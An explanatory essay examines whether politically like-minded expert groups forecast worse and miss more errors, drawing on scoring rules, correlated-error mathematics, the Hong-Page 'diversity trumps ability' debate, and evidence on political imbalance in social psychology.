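# Does Ideological Homogeneity Make Experts Worse at Forecasting and at Catching Errors?

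## The claim and how it can be tested

A group is ideologically homogeneous when most of its members share a political or moral outlook. Several expert professions fit this description, including American academic psychology. Critics of these professions say that people who share an ideology make the same mistakes and fail to notice them. If the critics are right, a like-minded group should forecast worse and miss more errors than a politically mixed group of equal skill.

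Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) made this case against social psychology, the field in which most of them worked, in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*. They placed the problem mainly in research on conservatives and on topics that matter to the political left, such as race and inequality. Even there, they did not think that most studies were wrong. They worried that researchers on charged topics, as a group, "may fail to converge upon the truth" when hardly any of them would frame the question differently.

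The philosopher Justin McBrayer goes further in *The Epistemic Benefits of Ideological Diversity* (2024). McBrayer argues that on ideologically contested issues, mixed groups are better at choosing questions, thinking of possible answers and weighing the evidence, so the public has reason to trust like-minded groups less than it does now. The argument is philosophical, and testing whether real groups behave this way requires data. The usual reply is that scholars are professionals who have learned to keep their politics out of their work. The education writer Rick Hess mocks this reply in *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?*

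### Shared bias and weak scrutiny

A common ideology could do damage along two pathways.

A bias that group members share pushes their judgements in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the resulting shared error. Suppose ten economists each forecast next year's growth one percentage point too high because they like the government in office. Their average is also a point too high, and adding ninety economists of the same party will not lower it. Economists who dislike the government would probably err the other way, so a group with both kinds would come closer to the truth, provided the two leanings are roughly similar in size.

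Two habits of mind could produce such a lean. One is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998) defined in *Confirmation Bias* as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. The other is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want. But Kunda (1990) pointed out in *The case for motivated reasoning* that they can reach that conclusion only if they can build a justification for it that looks reasonable. Ideology should therefore do the most harm where the evidence is thin or ambiguous, as it is in much forecasting.

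Weak scrutiny lets errors survive checking. The original mistake may not be political; someone might miscode a column in a spreadsheet. If the result pleases everyone in the group, nobody looks for the mistake, whereas somebody probably would if it displeased them. Duarte and colleagues argued that people are far better at finding flaws in other people's evidence than in their own, especially when those people disagree with them, and that peer review therefore protects a like-minded field less than it should. A finding can then become widely accepted because few people ever challenged it.

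The remedies differ as well. Outsiders who never speak to the group can correct a shared bias, because an organiser can average their estimates with the group's. Fixing weak scrutiny requires someone to read the work and object to it, so a mixed group whose minority keeps quiet does not scrutinise work any better.

Proof that individuals are biased would not settle whether like-minded groups do worse. Biased members may check one another well enough, and a mixed group may lose more from quarrelling than it gains from its variety. A group of scrupulously fair people can also miss a question because none of them thinks to ask it. The reply that Hess reports answers the charge of personal bias but does not rule out this possibility.

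### Ideology and other kinds of sameness

Sharing an ideology is different from being alike in age, sex and ethnicity, in profession, in methods, or in opinion on the question at hand. Economists who all vote the same way may disagree sharply about whether a recession is coming, and a panel with members of both parties may be unanimous because everyone learned the same model in graduate school. Viewpoint diversity is variety in people's opinions on the question at hand. Cognitive diversity is variety in how people represent and solve problems, whatever their opinions.

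*When (Non)Differences Make a Difference* (Solomon and Hall, 2023) used American appeals courts as a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances and not the researchers varied the groups. Judges on these courts normally sit in panels of three, and a panel may be mixed in sex and ethnicity while all its members share an ideology. Demographic diversity led to more complex thinking, the kind that acknowledges several sides of an issue and connects them, and through it to less ideological decisions. But it did so only on panels whose members shared an ideology, and the step from complex thinking to less ideological decisions appeared among the more conservative groups. This counts against a simple version of the critics' claim, since demographic diversity had these benefits only among like-minded judges, although a less ideological ruling is not necessarily a correct one.

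Evidence about one kind of diversity does not carry over to another. Duarte and colleagues cite research in which diversity of viewpoints and expertise has more consistent benefits than demographic diversity, and *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration* draws a similar contrast for scientific teams. Findings on demographic diversity conflict, and *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists conditions that might explain why, such as how egalitarian the group is. A study of mixed-sex teams is therefore weak evidence about mixed-party teams, whatever its result.

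### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance and four of them happen, calibration on those five is perfect. But five events are weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration. If the true chance of each had been only 60%, four out of five would still have happened about a quarter of the time.

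The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. The gap is 0.2 for each event that happened and 0.8 for the one that did not, so the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.64. They add up to 0.80, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.16. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and one who said 100% every time would have scored 0.20, so false certainty worsens the score even when most of the events happen.

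Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters would have no reason to state anything but their honest estimate. The original version counts both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large as today's. Brier also saw that calibration alone is not enough. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten days. Forecasting 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones and scored better, at about 0.095.

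Pooled scores can hide the fault that critics of like-minded groups have in mind. Suppose a group gives an 80% chance to each of many events, half of which its members hope for and half of which they dread. If 70% of the hoped-for events and 90% of the dreaded ones happen, the overall rate is 80% and the group looks perfectly calibrated, even though wishful thinking has skewed every forecast. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization guide to scoring weather forecasts, warns in general terms that pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance. Tests for ideological bias can avoid this problem by scoring welcome and unwelcome outcomes separately.

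### Scoring error detection

Error detection means noticing a flaw in a claim, method or plan before it does harm. A Brier score is not a suitable measure of it, because forecasters answer questions that someone else has posed, while reviewers have to notice that there is a question. A true conclusion also doesn't show that a study was free of flaws, because a badly designed study can reach the right answer by luck.

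Researchers therefore plant errors in a text and count how many of them readers find. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, test papers with nine major errors inserted in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, and short training courses barely helped. Reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. They may have checked the paper less carefully because they agreed with it, but the same pattern would appear if finding the errors caused the rejection.

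A count of caught errors can mislead, since a reviewer who objects to every sentence will catch every error. The WMO guide notes that a forecaster can similarly raise the hit rate just by forecasting rain more often. A fair measure therefore has to include false alarms, meaning objections to things that are sound, along with hits and misses. False alarms are harder to count, because an expert must decide whether each objection is valid.

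In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but the systems that caught more also tended to make more comments overall, and Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were wrong. The test does illustrate that a group catches more errors when its members miss different ones. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, while pooling all the systems brought the total to 93. The differences between the systems are not ideological, so this shows that variety can help detection but leaves open whether political variety does. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should have asked for. One would also expect a like-minded group to be weak at catching omissions, if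 its members all take the same things for granted.

### The comparison a proper test needs

The ideal test compares the accuracy of like-minded and mixed groups of equal skill on the same task, where the correct answer is known.

The groups must be equally skilled because good judges improve nearly any group. A superforecaster, someone whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, will probably improve a group's score whatever their politics. If the politically mixed groups happen to contain more superforecasters, the effect of skill will be mistaken for an effect of political diversity.

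Equal skill does not mean equal bias, however, and a researcher has to measure the two separately. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, found a way to do it for individuals. They asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate and migration as true or false. Skill is the standardised rate at which a person accepts true claims minus the standardised rate at which the person accepts false ones:

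d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into units of the normal curve. Bias is the gap between a person's performance on claims whose correct answer suits the left and on claims whose correct answer suits the right. That electric cars take more energy to build than petrol cars, for example, is true and suits the right. In samples of 446 and 1,359 people, bias proved distinct from education and political knowledge, so a team of well-informed people is not thereby a team of unbiased ones.

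A proper test would match people on skill, then randomly assign them to left-leaning, right-leaning and mixed groups. Researchers would record everyone's private answer before any discussion. The average of these answers would show shared bias, and the change after discussion would show whether members correct each other. To test error detection, researchers would plant equally serious flaws in both conclusions the group likes and ones it dislikes.

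Hardly any study has all of this. Research on working institutions, such as the research on judges, usually has no known answer to check judgments against. Studies that do have one usually test people individually, as Stolp and colleagues and Schroter and colleagues did. In *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan did assemble groups and score their forecasts of world events, but they mixed several traits at once, so the gain is hard to attribute to political diversity.

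These gaps have practical causes. Few questions both divide people politically and have a clear, early answer. In a field with almost no conservatives, a researcher cannot find enough of them to form mixed groups, and the few who stayed may be unusual. Studying groups also takes many participants, since two hundred volunteers in teams of five yield only forty teams to compare.

Another difficulty is that a group can be one-sided and right. Suppose a like-minded group gives an event an 80% chance, its opponents give it 40%, and it happens. The like-minded group's squared error is 0.04. A group drawn equally from both sides, with an average forecast of 60%, has a squared error of 0.16. Mixing made the forecast worse on this question because the like-minded group happened to lean toward the correct answer.

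During the 2024 US presidential election, critics said that betting markets overrated Donald Trump because bettors did not resemble voters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied Kalshi, an exchange where 86% of election traders were men and half were under 30. On the national race, Kalshi and the other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, where lower is better. The leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as a coin toss. The traders were not simply backing their own side, since the money came mostly from Democratic areas and went mostly to Republican positions. Among the most active traders, the direction of the bets had no relation to local politics.

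Crane and Strumpf express the distortion in a market price as the product of two factors: how unrepresentative the traders are, and how much their beliefs depend on the kind of people they are, with each trader weighted by money. If either factor is zero, so is the distortion. They argue that financial incentives shrink the second factor. They also stress that a market price is not an average of opinions, so the result does not transfer directly to a committee. One election is also a weak test, because a crowd of devoted Trump supporters would have scored well on that race and on the seven battleground states, all of which Trump won.

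The choice of questions can decide which group wins, so a test needs many questions, with answers that favour each side about equally often. Researchers with political views of their own may pick questions that suit their side. One safeguard is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the study together and agree on the test in advance.

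## What mathematical models predict

Mathematical models can show how much worse a group would perform if its members made the same mistakes, and how much it would improve by admitting people who make different ones. They cannot establish whether people who share an ideology do make the same mistakes.

### Why a crowd beats its average member

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Write x for one person's estimate and c for the average of all the estimates. Each person's error then has two parts, the person's distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

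x − θ = (x − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(x − c)(c − θ). Now average over everyone in the group. The cross term vanishes, because the distances above an average always cancel the distances below it. Rearranging the rest gives

(c − θ)² = average of (x − θ)² − average of (x − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. The spread is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the individual average.

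The identity also holds for probabilities, but it compares a crowd only with its own members, not with other crowds. In the earlier example, the group split between forecasts of 80% and 40% scored 0.16, which is better than its members' average of 0.20 but worse than the like-minded group's 0.04.

Adding diversity can increase the crowd's error, even though the spread is subtracted, because a new member changes the average individual error as well as the spread. If growth turns out to be 2% and two economists had forecast 1% and 3%, their average is exactly right. If an economist who forecast 7% replaces the one who forecast 3%, the spread rises from 1 to 9, but the average individual squared error rises from 1 to 13, so the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 4. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a similar case in which the spread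 more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan who popularised the identity, said in a lecture that the madness of crowds comes from like-minded people who are all wrong. Romaniega objects that a crowd can be wrong without being like-minded. The economists who forecast 1% and 7% disagree widely, yet their average is still two percentage points off. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in the book *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against picking a team for maximum diversity because its members would have to be very inaccurate.

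### Correlated errors

A model can predict the effect of a particular kind of diversity only if it specifies how the group members' errors are related. Suppose each of n forecasters has a typical error of s (the standard deviation), and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. When r is 0, one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

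The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². An average divides the sum by n, which divides the variance by n². The variance of the average forecast's error is therefore

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For independent forecasters this is just s² divided by their number. One can therefore ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the group. The answer is its effective number of forecasters:

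n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Take ten forecasters with a typical error of 10 percentage points each. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 3.2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the error is 7.4 points, and the ten are worth fewer than two independent forecasters. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps:

| Correlation | Typical error, 10 forecasters | Effective number | Typical error, 100 forecasters | Effective number |
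|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 10 | 1.0 points | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 5.3 | 3.3 points | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 1.8 | 7.1 points | 2.0 |

The effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.1, which might be hard to notice in practice, limits a crowd of any size to the accuracy of ten independent forecasters.

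Ideology is just one possible source of correlated errors. Forecasters also read the same polls and learn the same models, so political opponents' errors will usually correlate too.

### A bias that everyone shares

So far the errors have had no consistent direction. Suppose now that every forecaster also leans the same way by an amount b, question after question. The expected squared error of the average becomes

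b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Adding forecasters to a group reduces the random error in their average forecast but not the bias they share. With a shared bias of 5 points and independent random errors of 10 points each, the average of ten forecasts has a typical error of 5.9 points, and the average of a thousand has one of 5.0.

A less accurate forecaster can improve a group's average forecast by leaning the opposite way from the other members. Suppose nine forecasters each lean 5 points too high, and a tenth joins who leans 15 points too low. Each forecaster also makes independent random errors of 10 points. The newcomer's typical error is 18 points, compared with 11 for each of the others. Yet the group's typical error falls from 6.0 points to 4.4, because its average lean drops from 5 points to 3. If the newcomer had also leaned 5 points too high, the group's typical error would have fallen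 only to 5.9.

If we ignore random error, adding a person with the opposite lean improves the average of n people as long as the newcomer's lean is less than 2n + 1 times theirs. For a group of nine, the limit is 19 times, because one person in ten moves the average so little.

The newcomer helps only if the nine have a lean to correct. If they had none, the same newcomer would pull the average 1.5 points too low and raise the typical error from 3.3 points to 3.5. If the nine knew the size of their lean, they could subtract 5 points and wouldn't need the newcomer, but people rarely know the size of their own bias.

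### Blind spots in checking

Checking work differs from averaging because one person who spots a flaw may be enough. Suppose ten reviewers each catch 30% of flaws, about the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers found planted errors. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97%.

Now suppose that all ten reviewers miss the same half of the flaws, perhaps because those flaws favour a conclusion they like, and that each catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% of all flaws, so testing them individually on the share they catch would not reveal the shared blind spot. As a group they catch about 50%, which is practically every flaw in the half they can see, so adding more reviewers like them would achieve almost nothing.

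If an equally skilled person who is blind to the other half of the errors replaces one of the ten reviewers, the group catches 80%. Five reviewers of each kind catch 99%, more than the independent reviewers did. The first dissenter can therefore supply most of the benefit in checking, whereas one dissenter in ten has only a tenth of the weight in an average.

These figures apply only if the dissenter speaks up and the others accept a valid objection. They also leave out false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound passages, about 40% of sound passages will receive at least one objection.

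### "Diversity trumps ability"

Groups can also use their variety to search for a solution, which the essay *The Logic of Diversity* contrasts with averaging. In a search, each person may start where the last one got stuck, so their guesses depend heavily on one another. That dependence would make an average unreliable, but the search can still succeed.

The best-known model of such a search is in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation of cognitive diversity, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for high values. Each program has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A program with steps of 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with four points and eleven, and starts again. It stops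 when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 such programs by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten random ones. The programs in a team worked in relay until none could improve the result. Over 50 trials, the random teams averaged 94.53 and the teams of top performers 92.56. The best programs tended to have similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. With teams of twenty, the gap was smaller, with averages of 94.72 for the random teams and 93.78 for the top performers, because the top twenty were more varied than the top ten.

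Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability" and offered a theorem to explain it. The theorem assumes that:

- all problem solvers agree on how good each solution is, and one solution is the best;
- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver who tries again from its own stopping point gets no further;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population will move on;
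- one solver has a higher average score than any other;
- a team stops only where all its members are stuck.

Suppose solvers are drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed. Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N for which a random team of N₁ solvers outperforms the N₁ individually best solvers in a random pool of N. They first showed that for every solution short of the best, a large enough random team includes someone who can improve on it, so the team reaches the best solution. They then showed that in a large enough pool, the top performer appears so often that the best N₁ are all copies of that one solver, and they all get stuck at the same points.

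An example from Romaniega shows how this works. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Solver 1 can go from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can only go from b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 reaches a value of 0.75 and Solver 2 reaches 0.69. A thousand copies of Solver 1 that start at a will stop at b, but the two solvers together will go from a to b to c to d.

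#### The critics

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She first showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything. This satisfies the theorem's assumption that someone will always move on, but the team may never reach the best solution. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

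Thompson's larger complaint was that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that the whole population working together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails, so the group is bound to win. The result also depends on cloning. If there are only six distinct solvers, for example, the theorem might compare fifty random draws with the best fifty out of 10,000 draws, and those best fifty would all be copies of one solver. Employers cannot hire copies of one person, and human copies would divide the work. Thompson notes that ten people are unlikely to paint the same wall ten times, as ten copies of a program might.

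Defending Hong and Page in *Critical Review* in 2017, Kuehn argued that a tie-breaking rule is enough to handle the problem of equal values, since a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still buys one. Romaniega answers that the rule would only choose between the tied solutions, and nobody would know how to get from either of them to a better one. One can repair the theorem by assuming that somebody can always make a real improvement. Romaniega considers this assumption a concession, because the theorem then needs a member who is more able where the others fall short, not just a different one. Romaniega is right about the tie-breaking rule. But most people would want members of a diverse team to have abilities their colleagues lack anyway, so the repair does little to weaken Hong and Page's argument.

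Hong and Page's simulation held up better under criticism. Thompson reran it with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, and Thompson concluded that randomness explained Hong and Page's result. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) found that the problem was the measure, which compares step lengths position by position and so counts a program with steps 1, 2, 3 as entirely different from one with steps 3, 1, 2. When Grim and colleagues chose teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones.

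Grim and colleagues also found a serious limit to the original result. In their rerun, random teams of nine beat the top nine in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the values around the circle were random, so a program that did well on one circle was lucky and no more likely than any other to do well on the next. When they smoothed the circle so that neighbouring points had similar values, the same kinds of program did well consistently, as one would expect of real experts. Past a modest degree of smoothing, the teams of top performers took a small but steady lead. The random teams regained it when the programs had a wider range of step lengths, so neither diversity nor ability is better in general, even in this simple model.

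Romaniega went further and proved a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. One team consists of similar solvers who never make a solution worse. The other is as varied as possible, but one member makes one solution worse, and the team gives up when two members undo each other's moves. The able team always finds the best solution, while the varied team sometimes fails. Like Hong and Page's assumptions, these guarantee the conclusion, because the able team still includes someone who can improve every imperfect solution and only the varied team has a member who makes one worse.

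The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws the modest lesson from Hong and Page that the best team does not, by definition, consist of the best individuals. None of the criticism refutes this lesson, but it gives little support to the case for politically mixed groups. People with different politics do not necessarily use different methods, and they often disagree about which outcomes are good, whereas the theorem assumes that everyone ranks the solutions identically. The theorem comes closest to fitting a factual question on which both sides would recognise the right answer once they saw it. Hong and Page also left out the difficulty of communication, and they noted that people who see a problem differently may struggle to understand one another's solutions.

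### Research communities

A research community chooses what to study based on what it has already found, so an early error can persist in a way that it cannot in a single round of forecasts. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will help four or fewer about one time in six. If everyone trusts that result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake. But if the field has two camps, and each runs its own ten-patient trial and gives up only after a bad result in that trial, both will abandon the better treatment less than 3% of the time.

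Simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman support this reasoning. Either extreme starting beliefs or limited communication can help a scientific community by keeping rival approaches in use until good evidence arrives, but when both are present, the disagreement may never end. The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor similarly found that moderate confirmation bias often improves learning in simulated groups, while a stronger bias can harm it. Stubbornness can only preserve a variety of approaches that already exists, so it would not help a field whose members all hold the same theory.

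Communication can also divide a community that began with no disagreement. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents whose only goal was accuracy. Every agent started undecided about a claim, received occasional evidence that was sometimes wrong, and reported its opinion to its neighbours once it was fairly confident. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence but never communicated with anyone.

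Communication made the simulated agents more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others. According to Hahn and colleagues, the effect depends on whether messages carry new and true information or merely make opinions more alike. Communication also made groups more likely to contain agents who were virtually certain of opposite answers. This got worse when agents judged a source's reliability by whether it agreed with them, and worse still in larger networks. Real people who behaved this way would form camps even if they shared the same values. Each camp would see the other's disagreement as proof of unreliability, so a mixed group would not use its variety of opinion.

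In real politics, people on opposite sides tend to hold different views and to talk mostly to their own side. Bak-Coleman, Tokita and colleagues (2022), in *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, built a model to separate the effects of these two tendencies, using behaviour they had measured in people across the political spectrum. In the model, polarisation improved the crowd's judgement in some cases and harmed it in others. The outcome depended on who talked to whom and on how each side expressed and responded to knowledge, and those differences between the sides were probably specific to the context. An experiment supported the model, and a later section covers experiments of this kind.

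### When ideology should matter

The formula for correlated errors extends easily to political parties. Let p be the correlation between the errors of two forecasters from the same party, and q the correlation between the errors of two forecasters from opposing parties. Compare a group from one party with a group of the same size that draws half its members from each, and assume that everyone is equally skilled and that neither party has a constant lean. The variance of the mixed group's average is lower by

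s²(p − q)/2

whatever the size of the group. If p equals q, mixing the parties achieves nothing, however strongly the members feel about politics.

If ten forecasters again have typical errors of 10 points and p is 0.5, a one-party group has a typical error of 7.4 points. A mixed group has a typical error of 5.5 points if the errors of opponents are unrelated, so that q is 0. If q is 0.4, because both parties rely on much the same data, the mixed group's typical error is 7.1 points, and the improvement would be hard to detect in practice.

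The size of this gap also determines how much skill a group can give up for political balance without becoming less accurate. When q is 0, the five members from the other party could have typical errors of up to 16 points before the mixed group did worse than the one-party group. When q is 0.4, the limit is 11 points, so balancing the panel with noticeably weaker forecasters would make it less accurate.

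Ideology should therefore affect a group's forecasts when it makes allies' errors on the question being asked more alike than opponents' errors. It should affect error detection when allies overlook flaws that their opponents would notice. Both conditions can hold for one question and fail for another, even among the same people. Economists of both parties may fail to foresee a recession because they all watch the same indicators, and then divide along party lines over whether a tax cut caused the recovery. Mixing the parties would do little to improve their forecast of the recession but could considerably improve their judgement of the tax cut.

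## Political imbalance in psychology and the reliability of its findings

The most detailed case against ideological homogeneity concerns psychology. Duarte and colleagues argued that social psychology is politically one-sided, that the imbalance sometimes damages its science, that more political diversity would reduce the damage, and that hostility and discrimination help keep non-liberals out. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 33 commentaries, mostly by other psychologists, and a reply by the authors. Crawford (2015) summarised the reply in *Political diversity in social psychology*. No commentator denied that the imbalance could in principle distort the field's conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether recruiting more non-liberals would help.

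### How one-sided the field is

In the 1920s, American psychology professors were about as likely to report voting Republican as Democratic. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1. When Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers surveyed the main professional society for social and personality psychology, 85% of 292 respondents called themselves liberal, 9% moderate and 6% conservative. Conservatives made up 10% of the faculty who responded but only 2% of the graduate students and postdocs.

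The size of the imbalance depends on the issue. In a larger survey of the same society, 18% of respondents were conservative on economic issues and 10% on foreign policy, but only 4% on social issues. Some conservatives also keep quiet about their views. In 2011 Jonathan Haidt, one of the article's authors, asked the conservatives in an audience of about 1,000 at the society's annual meeting to raise their hands, and three people did. If the 6% figure applied to that audience, about 60 of them were conservative.

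The imbalance varies widely across other fields. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), in *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, cite a study of party registration among more than 12,000 professors at leading American institutions. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 3 to 1 in economics, 27 to 1 in sociology and 42 to 1 in anthropology.

Two commentaries questioned what such figures mean. In one, Binning and Sears doubted that social psychology had moved left. Party and ideology were uncorrelated among American voters in 1956, so many Republican psychologists of that time may have been liberals. The old surveys also grouped social psychologists with specialists in subjects such as perception. If the field has leaned left since the 1930s, as they believe, nobody can measure the effect of the imbalance by comparing the field's older and newer research.

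Centrists can share blind spots too, so it matters little here whether a field full of US Democrats counts as left-wing or moderate. Hilbig and Moshagen compared election manifestos from many countries and argued that such a field is not biased to the left, because Democrats are moderates by international standards.

### Values built into measures

Researchers can build into a questionnaire an assumption that their study is supposed to test. Feygina and colleagues (2010) set out to explain the "denial of environmental realities", and they counted people as denying these realities if they agreed that the Earth has plenty of resources for those who learn to develop them. Duarte and colleagues object that this vague statement is an opinion that no data could refute. They suggest that researchers could measure denial by showing people a time-lapse film of the sea rising over an island and asking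 whether the sea was rising. They also recommend a "turnabout test", which here means asking whether reviewers would accept a study of "the denial of the benefits of free market capitalism" that used equally vague items.

The political scientist Evan Charney found a similar mistake in the critics' own article. Duarte and colleagues had attributed part of the shortage of conservatives to liberals' greater openness to experience, a standard personality trait. Charney pointed out that one questionnaire for this trait gives people lower scores if they look to religious authorities for moral guidance. At least some of the link between openness and liberalism is therefore built into the measure. The article's six authors, who included a liberal, a centrist and two libertarians but no conservative, made this error despite their political variety.

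Researchers sometimes correct such errors without political opponents. Keith Stanovich and colleagues devised a scale of open-minded thinking that asked whether people would give up their "beliefs" given good evidence. Nearly two decades later, they noticed that religious respondents took the word to mean spiritual beliefs, which made them look more closed-minded than they were. Revising the scale greatly reduced the apparent gap between left and right. Still, a religious colleague would probably have spotted the problem sooner.

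### Questions that researchers avoid

A field can also go wrong by leaving an assumption untested. Duarte and colleagues say that for decades social psychologists declared stereotypes inaccurate without checking. Clark McCauley, one of the field's few avowed conservatives, began rigorous tests in 1978. Dozens of later studies found that many stereotypes, such as beliefs about which groups finish high school more often, describe group averages fairly accurately.

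Alice Eagly, a social psychologist, called the article's account a caricature. Gordon Allport, a founder of research on stereotypes, wrote in the 1950s that stereotypes might contain a "kernel of truth". Eagly and Wendy Wood had reviewed many studies showing that beliefs about sex differences match the data moderately to very well, apparently without angering their colleagues. Eagly did agree that most research on stereotypes is about the harm they do rather than their accuracy, which is consistent with the complaint that politics influences the choice of topics.

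A comparison with Eastern Europe supports that complaint. Bilewicz and colleagues surveyed 132 social psychologists in four countries. Like their American and British colleagues, those in Hungary and Poland leaned left on social issues, but they leaned right on economic ones. Eastern European social psychologists often studied complaining, feelings of entitlement and belief in an unjust world, and tended to treat these as pathologies. Western researchers more often studied why people justify the existing system. Bilewicz and colleagues think that middle-class academics everywhere treat the attitudes of low-status groups as problems to explain. If they are right, researchers share a bias that is not necessarily left-wing.

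### Unflattering conclusions about opponents

Members of a like-minded field may also misdescribe the people they disagree with. In a study by the psychologist Bob Altemeyer, people who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of deference to authority and tradition, favoured mandatory Christian prayer in American schools over mandatory Muslim prayer in Arab ones. Low scorers opposed both, and Altemeyer concluded that they were more consistent. Jarret Crawford, another of the article's authors, suspected that low scorers disliked all mandatory prayer. When he asked about voluntary prayer instead, high scorers still favoured Christians, but low scorers favoured Muslims.

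Crawford is a liberal, as Duarte and colleagues acknowledge, so his example shows that researchers can challenge a conclusion that favors their own side. Eagly argued that the field tends to correct its biases over time. Critics reply that a more varied field would correct them faster. The remaining disagreement is about speed, and slow correction can do harm if courts, schools or employers act on a mistaken finding in the meantime.

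Greater political balance could create a new bias. Peter Ditto and colleagues had combined more than 30 studies and found that liberals and conservatives favoured evidence that suited their views almost equally. They still warned against an "equivalency bias", in which researchers assume that both sides must have equal strengths and weaknesses. Hibbing, Smith and Alford added that the sides do differ in some ways. In their research, conservatives respond more strongly to negative images and sounds, but the three researchers do not regard this as a defect. Duarte and colleagues had wrongly accused them of calling conservatives "hyper-responsive".

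### Why there are so few conservatives

Duarte and colleagues argue that liberals dominate the field partly through self-selection and partly because conservatives face discouragement and discrimination. They accept that liberals are more interested in academic careers, and that a field with a liberal reputation will attract more liberals. They reject the explanation that liberals are more intelligent, because social liberalism and economic conservatism are both associated with higher verbal ability in the studies they review.

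In Inbar and Lammers' survey, 14 of 17 conservatives and 18 of 25 moderates reported a hostile climate for their political beliefs, compared with 18 of 266 liberals. Among the liberals, 82% admitted they would be at least slightly inclined to vote against a conservative job candidate in favor of an equally qualified liberal. The samples were small and made up of people who chose to respond, and the survey measured stated inclinations rather than actual discrimination. Hibbing and colleagues think few conservatives would want to be social scientists even if the climate improved.

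Research gets less scrutiny when conservatives stay away from the field, whether or not they do so by choice. Hostility reduces scrutiny further by silencing those who do join. Jim Everett, a conservative graduate student at the time, wrote that more than one professor had advised him to hide his views. He described a social dilemma in which each conservative is safer staying quiet, but the field then loses the benefit of their dissent. Inbar and Lammers argued that the quickest improvement would be to tolerate the political diversity the field already has.

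### Would more conservatives improve the science?

The statistician Andrew Gelman and the sociologist Neil Gross wrote the commentary most directly relevant to this question. They had seen no good evidence that politically mixed fields produce better research or have fewer failed replications, and they knew of no systematic attempt to find out. They also noted that the evidence that viewpoint diversity helps comes from small groups, whereas the proposal concerns whole disciplines.

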